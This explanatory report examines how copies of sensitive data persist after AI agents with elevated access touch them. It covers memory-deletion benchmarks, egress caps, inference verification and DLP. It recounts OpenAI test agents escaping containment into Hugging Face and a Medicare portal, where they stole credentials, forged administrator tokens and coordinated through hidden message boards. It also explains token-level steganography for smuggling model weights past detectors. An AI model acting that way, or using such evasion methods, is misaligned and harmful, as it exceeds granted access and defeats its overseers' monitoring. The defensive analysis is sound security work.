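Some information survives even after the owner has found every copy. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around 456 invented secrets in long conversations. One secret is that a company has hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. One message states this outright, but anyone can also work it out by combining other messages that mention the contract, the firm's owner, her husband and his job.

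For each secret, the authors marked the messages that state it, *D*, and every smallest group of other messages that implies it. Each such group is a set *S*. Deleting a set of messages *X* removes the secret only if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

The owner has to delete every direct statement and at least one message from each group. An average secret had about 16 groups, but they overlapped so much that deleting three well-chosen messages would remove at least one from every group.

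Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models and tried progressively wider deletions. After each, they gave the model whatever remained of the marked messages, or of notes derived from them, and asked a multiple-choice question about the secret:

| What the owner deletes | Secrets the model can still work out |
|---|---|
| The messages that state the secret, and everything derived from them | 85 to 99% |
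| Also the ten closest matches from a search of the memory | 48 to 86% |
| Instead of the closest matches, ten messages that a language model picks from the top twenty | 39 to 76% |

The ranges cover the different designs and models. One design stored only the original messages, with no summaries, so surviving copies cannot explain why the model could still work out 59 to 62% of the secrets after the search-based deletion. The search looked for messages that resembled the deletion request, and it found only about half of the relevant ones because they can be about different subjects, such as a dinner and a contract.

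An owner who tested a deletion by questioning the agent would greatly underestimate how much data was left. In the same design, after a language model had chosen what to delete, the agent answered only 8 to 11% of the questions through its normal search, but the model answered 41 to 46% when it received the surviving evidence directly.

These trails of evidence were handwritten and deliberately redundant, so the percentages would probably be lower for a fact that came up only once. The model was also given exactly the right messages, whereas a thief would have to find them. But the difficulty is still real for personal data, because removing the customer's name from the agent's notes does little to hide her if other notes record her employer, job title and the town where she lives.

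### Tracing everything that came from one record

The clean-up in AfterDeleteBench worked because the software knew which summaries came from which records. Ohrimenko gives a rule for recording this in general. If the context window contained message *m* when the model wrote *m′*, then *m* may have influenced *m′*, and also anything that the model later wrote with *m′* in view. The set of messages to delete along with *m* is

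Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m′*) for every *m′* written with *m* in the context window.

The rule is deliberately cautious. It includes messages unrelated to *m* because nobody can tell from outside which parts of the context the model used. The defensive agent read row 17 at 13:00. If the row or a summary of it stayed in the context window, the set would contain everything the agent wrote during the next three hours, including the incident report.

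Ameur and colleagues measured the cost of this caution. Suppose an owner deletes a random fraction *p* of the original messages, and a derived memory depends on *f* of them, directly or through older summaries. The chance that the memory survives is about

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If the owner deletes 1% of the messages, a memory that depends on four messages survives 96% of the time, but one that depends on 100 survives only 37% of the time. Experiments closely matched these figures. When the model wrote its notes from whole sessions and earlier summaries, deleting 1% of the turns in two conversations removed 64.4% of the derived memories, compared with 3.9% when it wrote from only four turns at a time. An owner who expects to delete things later can therefore keep more memories by letting the model see less when it writes each note.

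They also tried a more selective rule that counted only the three most similar items in the context as sources. It removed far fewer memories but left traces of 3 of the 35 secrets, while the cautious rule left none. They made the descendants unreadable by destroying encryption keys instead of searching for each copy.

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 135 deletion requests to six current memory systems. To pass, a system had to have stored the fact, remove it so that simple tricks could not extract it, keep unrelated memories, and remain able to learn similar facts. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests. Some left the information recoverable, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

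None of these experiments involved elevated access. They used invented secrets, mostly in conversations, so their percentages are not the odds that row 17 will survive in a real company's systems. Copies should arise in much the same way, though, because an agent's memory can store a tool's output just as it stores a user's message.

Yao and colleagues propose replaying the session instead. The software restores the agent to its state just before it read the secret, then repeats the later steps without it. If the agent read row 17 at step 60 of 240, the software has to repeat 181 steps. They prove that the result matches that of an agent that never saw the row, but the proof holds only if the agent did nothing after step 60 with a lasting effect outside the session. An agent hunting an intruder changes firewall rules, closes accounts and sends messages, so it would rarely meet that condition.

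A record of descent also covers only the systems that keep it. Ameur and colleagues state that no storage scheme can reach data that somebody copied out before the deletion request. If the agent sent the customer's phone number to the fraud-detection service at 14:10, a complete record would show the company when the number left, but not what the service did with it afterwards.

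## What happened to the copies made in the AI agent breaches of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data. OpenAI meant to confine the agents to a closed test environment, and nobody had granted them access to anything beyond it, so there was no grant to expire at a set time. The copies still raise the same problem as those in the four-hour example, because a copied file works the same way however its holder got access to the original. Both companies published detailed accounts, so readers can trace some of the copies from one machine to the next.

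OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit faults in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went looking for them there.

Old copies of other people's credentials helped the agents get in. On 9 July, agents found a login in an archive of a public paste site. It was for an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The next day, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The owners could have replaced all of these credentials to make the old copies useless, but they probably did not know that anyone could see them.

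### What the agents took and where they put it

These are the main copies that OpenAI describes:

| What the agents copied | Where the copies went |
|---|---|
| Four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code | Out through Hugging Face's private network, then as a bundle to its cloud storage |
| A 16 MB private archive of CyberGym, a related security benchmark | A public Hugging Face dataset, encrypted and in five parts |
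| A 731 MB private CyberGym file | A customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company, and a few hours later OpenAI's research environment |
| Hugging Face credentials, including some for its private network, cloud accounts, source code and staff messaging | A message board that the agents shared, and the account at Organization 1 |
| The key that signs administrator tokens for OpenAI's software package server | An outside site |

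A code repository usually keeps its history, so a copy can include material that the developers deleted long ago. OpenAI says the data taken included the full history of one of the four repositories.

The credentials spread fastest. Twenty-six minutes after the agents first made a Hugging Face machine disclose its settings, they posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board they had improvised on OpenAI's package server. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. An investigator would have to assume that any of them might have a posted credential. One agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

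Agents also passed data to each other through public places. On the evening of 11 July, one agent read four files of results that another had taken from Hugging Face's machines and left in a public dataset. The agent that read the files never connected to those machines, so in Miller and Shapiro's terms it had authority without permission.

### Copies that bystanders collected

Anyone could read the data in those public places, and at least one outside group did. Its threat-intelligence software automatically catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories that the agents used for storage, and retrieved 510 of them. The group reports in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* that its collection includes stolen files with most of their contents intact.

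Hugging Face can delete the two repositories, but that won't delete the group's copies. The group published its findings to help defenders, so its copies may do little harm, but others could have downloaded the same files without announcing it. The uploads the group recorded cover about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours. OpenAI adds that agents also returned results through public paste sites, whose operators may keep copies.

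The encrypted CyberGym archive is safer because a stranger with all five parts would still need the key to read it. But agents could pass keys to each other as easily as files. In another case, agents posted Hugging Face secrets publicly, and agents in separate tests downloaded and decrypted them. Encryption also hides a file's contents from software that inspects outgoing data.

### Why some stolen credentials stopped working

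On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the account at Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already rotated two of the credentials. The rotation made every copy of those two useless, including those on the message board and any that a stranger had downloaded, without anyone having to find the copies.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk by OpenAI in which Hugging Face's answer seems to cover all the credentials OpenAI had found. In its later technical report, OpenAI claims this for only two credentials, so the narrower version is safer. In either version, the answer helped both companies realise they were investigating the same intrusion. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

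The agents took a key to Hugging Face's private network at 20:18 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and downloaded the source code repositories through that network at 00:50 on Monday, about 28 and a half hours later. Replacing the key on Sunday morning would have closed that route, but it was replaced only after the download, when the agents already had the code.

Agents stole OpenAI's own signing key on 13 July. The package server recognised administrators by tokens signed with this key, so anyone who had the key could make a token that the server would accept. The agents made themselves an administrator token, and revoking it would have achieved little because they could have signed another.

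On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found signing-key material in the package server's cache, where the server keeps files for reuse. OpenAI attributes the material to earlier activity connected with the incident. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read it without logging in. The key was encrypted, but the agents also found what they needed to decrypt it, along with code for forging tokens. They signed a new token, which the server accepted, giving them administrator access. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this, because the second model needed only the files.

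That access led to more copying. During the same run, the agents obtained tokens for the service where OpenAI stores other credentials. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from that service on 19 July, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. To be safe, OpenAI would have to replace all 956.

The outcomes differed because Hugging Face had noticed the theft and replaced the stolen credentials, while the old signing key still worked. OpenAI had apparently not discovered the key's theft, as it traced the removal only in the investigation that began on 19 July. The copies' locations do not explain the difference. The Hugging Face credentials were in an outside company's storage, where Hugging Face could not delete them, but the signing-key material was on OpenAI's own server, where an administrator could have deleted it in seconds.

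Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used an AI model to work out which credentials the agents had touched from a log of more than 17,000 actions. This took hours instead of days. The model ran on the company's own hardware, so the analysis did not send the credentials in the log to anyone else. Staff had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A blocked request still reaches the provider, so an investigator who includes a stolen credential in one makes another outside copy.

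### What the companies revoked, rebuilt and removed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. If a system outside Hugging Face accepted the same secret, only the user could replace it there.

OpenAI had more to clean up on its own network. Its responders:

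- stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones;
- shut down six workloads that the models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts;
- disabled 311 repositories on the package server that the agents had used as message boards;
- preserved the public files in the account at Organization 1 and had them removed;
- reinstalled compromised machines and began to rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage;
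- removed the package server from the research environment;
- moved saved versions of the main model involved to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, and began to change the encryption keys.

Most of these steps reverse changes to OpenAI's own systems, but a search can miss something even there. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. Its staff later identified another saved version and shut it down on 29 July. This version was a file on the company's own computers, and the people looking for it knew what it was.

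An earlier clean-up had also failed to stop the agents. On 5 July, OpenAI found that they had taken control of the package server, so it took the server offline, revoked their credentials and had a rebuilt server running the next day. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the first message board existed. The rebuild removed the old messages but not any habits the model had learned from exchanging them, which were in its weights.

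### What neither company could verify

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. On 27 July it published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's August technical report lists the CyberGym archive, the 731 MB file and rows from private datasets, but does not link them to the five datasets. The two lists may describe the same data under different names.

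Both accounts depend on what the investigators could recover. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which covers only the roughly 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". The agents may have taken other actions that left no surviving record. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check its understanding of what the models had done. Their help makes errors less likely, but the advisers also cannot examine disks that belong to strangers.

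Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends describing access, modification and publication in separate sentences, because a reassuring finding about one can be mistaken for a finding about all three. For example, Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but that finding doesn't show who has the private source code.

Neither Hugging Face, in its first disclosure, nor OpenAI, in its technical report, claims that every copy is gone. OpenAI does not report what happened to the four repositories, or whether anyone has erased the 731 MB file from the container at Modal and from its own research environment. It reports the removal of public files from the account at Organization 1, but not whether anyone had downloaded them first. OpenAI controls the disks in its research environment, so it could at least search them and publish the result.

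Deleting every copy at once would also have destroyed evidence. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials because its staff had preserved the agents' files, and those credentials helped connect the two investigations. Investigators need some of the copies at least until the owner knows what was in them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

A smaller breach in June left the owner with much less information to work from. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Again, nobody had granted it access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to Australia's parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

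OpenAI described the breach in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

Services Australia can delete the test file, but not anything that OpenAI still has. The email, as Information Age quotes it, does not say whether OpenAI kept the program files and settings. OpenAI must have kept some record of the session, because it could describe the agent's actions months later and offered the agency supporting evidence. That record might contain only the commands, or also the text that the server returned.

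The agency also had no chance to respond early, because OpenAI did not email it until 10 September, 83 days after the breach on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. If the settings had included a password, it could have kept working for those 83 days, as OpenAI's signing key did for six. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have remained undiscovered without the email. The public account of what was copied therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, whose agent copied it, though Services Australia confirmed that the fault in its portal was real.

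OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records of its agents' work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025. The material under review is about 50 petabytes, and Information Age puts the cost at more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The records may still contain some of the data that its agents read on those organisations' systems, and OpenAI needs the records to find out whose data it is.

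## Can egress limits stop a copy from leaving?

Egress is data leaving a controlled environment, such as a company's network. A copy normally leaves through equipment the company controls. Limits there can delay a terabyte of model weights for days or months, but they barely delay a 32-byte key unless they block all traffic.

### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is to block all outbound traffic. If the block works, no data can leave, even if it is small or disguised. The defensive agent could work under such a block only if its model ran on the company's own hardware, because otherwise every step sends text to the model's developer. Blocks can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's engineers have put the most effort into access boundaries, such as sandboxes and egress controls,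 and that many of the most surprising security failures have also occurred there.

A company that needs some outside connections can set its firewall to allow only listed destinations, which blocks transfers to an unknown server abroad. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* points out that the same rule can stop an intruder's malicious software from downloading the rest of its code. But the firewall checks only where data is going, so it lets through anything addressed to a listed destination. The agents in the July breach put stolen files in a public Hugging Face dataset and in a container at Modal, and an AI company might well have both services on its list. The company would also have to restrict which accounts on those services the agent can write to.

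The company can also compare the volume of outgoing data with a baseline, the amount its machines normally send. This works even if the data is encrypted and the destination is on the list. Suppose the servers in the four-hour example normally send 20 GB a day. The model weights equal 50 days' traffic, so a fast transfer would be obvious. The customer table would add only 10% to one day's traffic, which could pass for normal variation, and the key would be too small to notice. The baseline is also less reliable during an intrusion, because investigators may be moving large logs.

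Monitoring each machine separately could also miss a theft spread across many machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is only 100 MB per server, and the theft could be over before anyone can react.

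A cap on the rate of outgoing data works even if nobody recognises a theft. It slows an encrypted file sent to a listed destination as much as any other traffic. But it also slows ordinary work, and a small file can get out under almost any cap. Unlike data loss prevention software, these four limits all work without inspecting what the data contains.

### The four-hour grant under a cap

Suppose the company caps its total outbound traffic at 1 MB per second. The time a copy needs to leave is its size divided by the cap:

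| Item | At 1 MB per second | At 32 kB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key, 32 bytes | At once (32 millionths of a second) | At once (a thousandth of a second) |
| Customer table, 2 GB | About 33 minutes | About 17 hours |
| Model weights, 1 TB | About 11.6 days | About a year |

At 1 MB per second, at most 14.4 GB can leave during the four-hour grant. That is enough for seven copies of the customer table but only 1.4% of the weights.

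The second column assumes a cap that would make a theft of the weights take a year. Dividing 1 TB by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives about 32 kB per second. Under that cap, less than a quarter of the customer table could leave during the grant, but that would still expose those customers' data. The cap would also disrupt ordinary work, since one 10 MB email attachment would use the company's entire outbound allowance for five minutes. Capping only the servers that store the weights would be more practical, if they rarely need to send much.

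These calculations assume that the thief gets the whole allowance, so the theft would take longer if other traffic used part of it. They also assume that the cap covers all exits combined, including backup links, and that nobody carries out a disk. A separate cap of 1 MB per second on each machine would be far weaker, because the 10,000 servers in Rinberg and colleagues' example could each send their 100 MB share in 100 seconds.

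The limit of 14.4 GB also depends on the transfer stopping at 16:00. Revocation might not stop it if the agent has already copied the weights to storage it uses every day. An outbound cap does not slow copying inside the company, where a fast network could move 1 TB in minutes. The agent could then keep sending the weights out for the next 11.6 days. The cap would give the company time to find and delete the internal copy, but this helps only if somebody looks for it.

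Finally, the calculations use the full size of each item. A thief who can compress the weights has fewer bytes to send, so their size offers less protection.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments where Anthropic keeps model weights. Anthropic reasons that weights are so large that limiting outbound traffic makes their size an advantage for the defender. It also monitors traffic volume, and its security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a possible theft.

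*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the company's egress limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, many of which follow established practice. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, which suggests that they were not yet that low. Setting the limits had already improved the company's ability to detect and respond to problems, because staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

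The same report describes a form of just-in-time access in which employees who need the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. But Anthropic's Level 3 protections do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", who the company says include anyone who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights. An AI agent with elevated access to the weights would fit that description.

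In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes the fairly modest claim that the bandwidth controls slow large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights and make it easier to detect. It lists these controls first among ten notable ones. The list also includes cloud policies against writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, which would help against a thief who uses an otherwise permitted cloud service.

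*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says the next risk report lists the same kinds of control. Anthropic has redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth controls have a known weakness. The descriptions also omit the bandwidth limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. According to the blog, Anthropic expects protection to become harder as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security. A cap has to cover every place that stores the weights, so each new provider is another place where it could be missing.

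Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and described bandwidth controls as a step toward this. In its May 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under very strict security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mainly tested how much the restrictions would slow work, and Anthropic did not focus on adding matching physical security.

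### Hidden data in a model's answers

Even a well-isolated model server needs an outbound connection to send customers its answers, which can total hundreds of gigabytes a day at a large provider. A cap that made sending 1 TB take a year would allow only 2.7 GB a day, too little for such a provider to serve its customers.

An attacker who has taken over the server can hide data in the model's answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. The attacker can make the server pick tokens that encode the data instead. Where "big" and "large" are both plausible, for example, "big" might stand for 0 and "large" for 1. An accomplice then sends ordinary questions and reads the bits from the replies. This is a form of steganography,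 which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Filters that search for strange text are likely to miss it because each word is plausible.

Inference verification checks whether the server picked its tokens honestly. A computer's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, and the same seed should produce the same choices again. Rinberg and colleagues use this as follows:

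1. The server that passes messages between customers and the model logs each question, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation for a random sample of answers.
3. At each position, it compares the token that the customer received with the one that the seed should have produced.
4. Security staff investigate any large discrepancies.

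The check takes less computing time than writing the original answer because the trusted server already has the whole text and can process every position at once, instead of waiting for each token before calculating the next.

Honest servers produce some mismatches too. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result and tip a close choice between two tokens. In the experiments, about 2% of positions were close enough for this to happen. The checker has to tolerate such mismatches, and a thief can hide data in them. If *A* is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at a given position, that position can carry at most

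log₂ |*A*| bits.

A token position can carry one bit if the check accepts two tokens there, and nothing if it accepts only one. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a 500-token answer can carry about 10 bits. Without the check, a server that could choose any of 131,072 tokens could send 17 bits at each position, or 8,500 bits in the whole answer.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check left a thief with less than 0.5% of the original capacity, making a theft at least 200 times slower. If a server sends 1,000 GB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Capping the server's output at about 58 kB per second would slow the thief equally, but it would also restrict honest answers, which the check allows at the full rate. The false-alarm rate is unclear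 because the paper reports it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions.

The result holds only if the thief cannot alter the checker or its logs, predict which answers it will sample, or signal in some other way, such as through the timing of messages.

The method also detects only interference with the model's output. If the defensive agent's model writes the signing key into an answer without interference, the checker's copy, given the same question and seed, will write the key too, and every token will match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude a similar case, in which a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Inference verification can therefore protect the company from a compromised model server, but not from the agent itself.

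Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic to detect changes. The signing has exposed one rare, harmless fault.

### Checking after every answer

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens but leave it to each company to combine the scores and decide when to raise an alarm. This is difficult because a patient thief may leave very little evidence in any one answer. A more sensitive alarm will eventually go off on legitimate traffic because the server sends so many answers.

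Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a detector that adds up evidence over many answers. Staff can check it after every answer, indefinitely, with less than a 1% chance that it will ever raise a false alarm. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

The detector looks for mismatches where the choice between tokens was not close, since rounding rarely changes those. A first set of 125 answers from a trusted server fixes seven thresholds for how close a choice was. Another 125 show how often honest answers contain a mismatch beyond each threshold. The evidence for each threshold starts at 1, and after every answer the detector multiplies it by

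1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch beyond the threshold and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often such a mismatch occurs on an honest server. The detector uses earlier answers to set *λ*, which determines how strongly it reacts to the next one.

If *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If an honest server produces these mismatches in one answer out of ten, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If a compromised server produces them in every second answer, the evidence is multiplied by 2.75 every two answers and passes 200 within 12 answers.

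The detector averages the evidence for all seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Jean Ville proved that a quantity that starts at 1, never falls below zero and is never expected to rise has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. That accounts for half of the 1% limit, and the other half covers the possibility that *q* is too low.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the detector on four open models. When the thief did not know the seed, it flagged all 1,000 simulated sequences for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

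A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because he can choose to hide bits only where two tokens are nearly tied, so his mismatches look like rounding errors. On Qwen3-32B, the detector always caught such a thief when he sent 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, he could send 0.0304 bits per token for 250 answers without triggering an alarm. That model produces more mismatches even when no one is hiding data, so the thief's are harder to detect.

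They also tested the token scores from the 2025 paper, with an alarm that went off at the first token in the most suspicious category. The alarm missed every thief who lacked the seed and went off in every honest sequence used for comparison. But they added the alarm rule themselves, so the test does not contradict the 2025 paper's limit on how much data a thief can send.

The 1% guarantee applies only while the questions, the model and the serving equipment remain similar to those in the trusted period. After a software update or a change in the kinds of questions customers ask, the company might have to recalibrate the detector. The simulated thefts also relied on an accomplice who received information about token probabilities with each answer. Some large providers do not supply this information, but a thief could use a slower code that works without it.

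Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a rate of a few hundredths of a bit per token could slow bulk theft of weights sufficiently, but does not protect small secrets. In the four-hour example, extracting the 256-bit signing key at 0.0304 bits per token would take about 30 answers of the average length in the test. If a server sent 1,000 GB of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, a thief would need nearly three years to extract the weights but only about two days to extract the customer table. Neither the key nor the table would normally be on a model server, but whatever the defensive agent reads from them goes there in its requests.

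## What copying can data loss prevention and data labels catch?

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing data and blocks or reports what looks protected. It can catch an emailed signing key, which is far too small to trigger a limit on traffic volume. But it may not recognise the key if its form has changed. Data labels avoid this problem because they record where data came from, whatever its current form, but they work only inside systems that check them.

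### How DLP recognises protected data

The simplest method is a pattern rule, which describes the data's format. For example, a payment card number is a string of digits whose last digit is a checksum of the others. Pattern rules need few resources, and the company can write them without listing the data it wants to protect. They work badly for the signing key in the four-hour example because the key, when written as 64 hexadecimal characters, has the same format as a type of file checksum that is common in software logs.

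Exact matching compares outgoing values with a list of protected ones. The list normally holds hashes, which are short codes calculated from the values, so that the DLP server does not need the originals. This suits the key, since a random 256-bit number will not turn up by chance. It is riskier for phone numbers, because anyone who steals the list can hash every possible number until the codes match. The list is therefore a derived copy of the customer table unless the company includes a secret value when calculating the hashes.

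For longer texts, the software can fingerprint the document. It splits the text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, hashes each run, and looks for the same hashes in outgoing messages. This can catch one paragraph copied into an otherwise new email.

A trained classifier learns from examples what protected text looks like, so it can flag a document without a list or a registered original to compare it with. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that combines pattern rules with such a model, because whether a number is sensitive can depend on the text around it. Both run on the company's own systems and inspect text before it goes to an outside AI provider. Checking at that point is useful because an agent with a hosted model sends out its whole context window at every step. The paper claims only that the checks reduce exposure, because their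 accuracy varies with the type of data.

These methods cannot match data that the software cannot read. An encrypted file looks like random bytes, so DLP software can only flag it as unreadable, and blocking all such files would also stop legitimate encrypted backups. The software can reverse common forms of re-encoding, which writes the same data in another notation, but not encodings it doesn't support.

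Paraphrasing can defeat fingerprinting because it changes the words while keeping the meaning. If a rewrite leaves each word in place independently with probability *w*, an eight-word run survives with probability *w*^8. A light edit that keeps 90% of the words leaves 43% of the runs intact, which is enough for a match. A rewrite that keeps half the words leaves only 0.4%, so the fingerprint probably won't match, though a classifier may still recognise the subject. Agents summarise text as part of their ordinary work, so fingerprinting can fail even when nobody is trying to evade the software.

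### A thousand false alarms for ten real leaks

Suppose a company sends a million messages a day and ten of them contain a real leak. Its DLP software detects 99% of leaks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless messages. Each day it raises

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts;
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time analysts. If the software blocks messages instead of reporting them, it stops about 1,000 legitimate messages a day.

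The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If *π* is the share of messages that leak, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Because the base rate *π* is tiny, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the detection rate *d*. Perfect detection would add only one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would make about half of all alerts true.

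In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect in a related kind of software, which detects agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in text the agent reads (prompt injection). Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples in the eleven published evaluations they reviewed. They assumed a more realistic 2%. At that rate, one detector had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, even though it ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time.

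Their results also suggest that detection is harder when an agent has elevated access, because the agent is likely to use tools and files it does not normally use. As agents used more tools that were missing from the training data, the better detectors lost their advantage, and they did worse than the others once fewer than about half of the tool calls were to familiar tools.

A short grant keeps the number of messages manageable. If the defensive agent sends 2,000 messages during its four hours, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces two false alerts, so the company can hold every flagged message until a person has looked at it. DLP is therefore much more practical for checking one elevated agent than for monitoring the whole company.

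### When the text contains no clue

Some leaks look harmless even to a careful reader. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a staff-planning sheet that the personnel department has left there temporarily. The engineer isn't allowed to see it, but nothing in the file's name or contents indicates this.

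Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar cases in which sharing was allowed. Five current models broke the hidden rule in 90 to 98% of the risky cases. A DLP-style checker that examined only the content classified 68.8% of the agents' runs correctly, compared with about half for allowing everything. A checker that could also look up the attributes of each document and recipient classified 93.0% correctly.

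This test is one of the few direct measurements of content inspection on AI agents, but it provides little evidence about the products companies buy. Wu and Gong built the simple checker for comparison and do not present it as a commercial system. They also deliberately removed every textual clue from the files. The test does show that better text recognition cannot solve this type of case, because the answer depends on who is allowed to read the document.

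### Following one labelled record to a blocked email

A data label is a tag that records this kind of fact and travels with the data inside a system. Information-flow control uses labels to decide where data and anything computed from it may go. Its usual rules go back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning, who arranged labels in a lattice. In this ordering, any two labels have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. An output gets the join of its inputs' labels, and the system checks that label against a rule before the output leaves.

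Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. One of their labels is the set of people who may read the data. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the permitted readers of two inputs, the permitted readers of anything made from both are

*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

The agent may send a message to a group of recipients *R* only if every recipient is a permitted reader (*R* ⊆ *S*).

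Row 17 of the customer table, with the phone number that the intruder changed, would pass through the defensive agent like this:

| Time | What the agent does | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Starts with a description of the task | Anyone |
| 13:00 | Reads row 17, which support and security staff may see | Support and security staff |
| 13:20 | Reads a login record, which security and network staff may see | Security staff |
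| 14:05 | Writes a summary that mentions the new phone number | Security staff |
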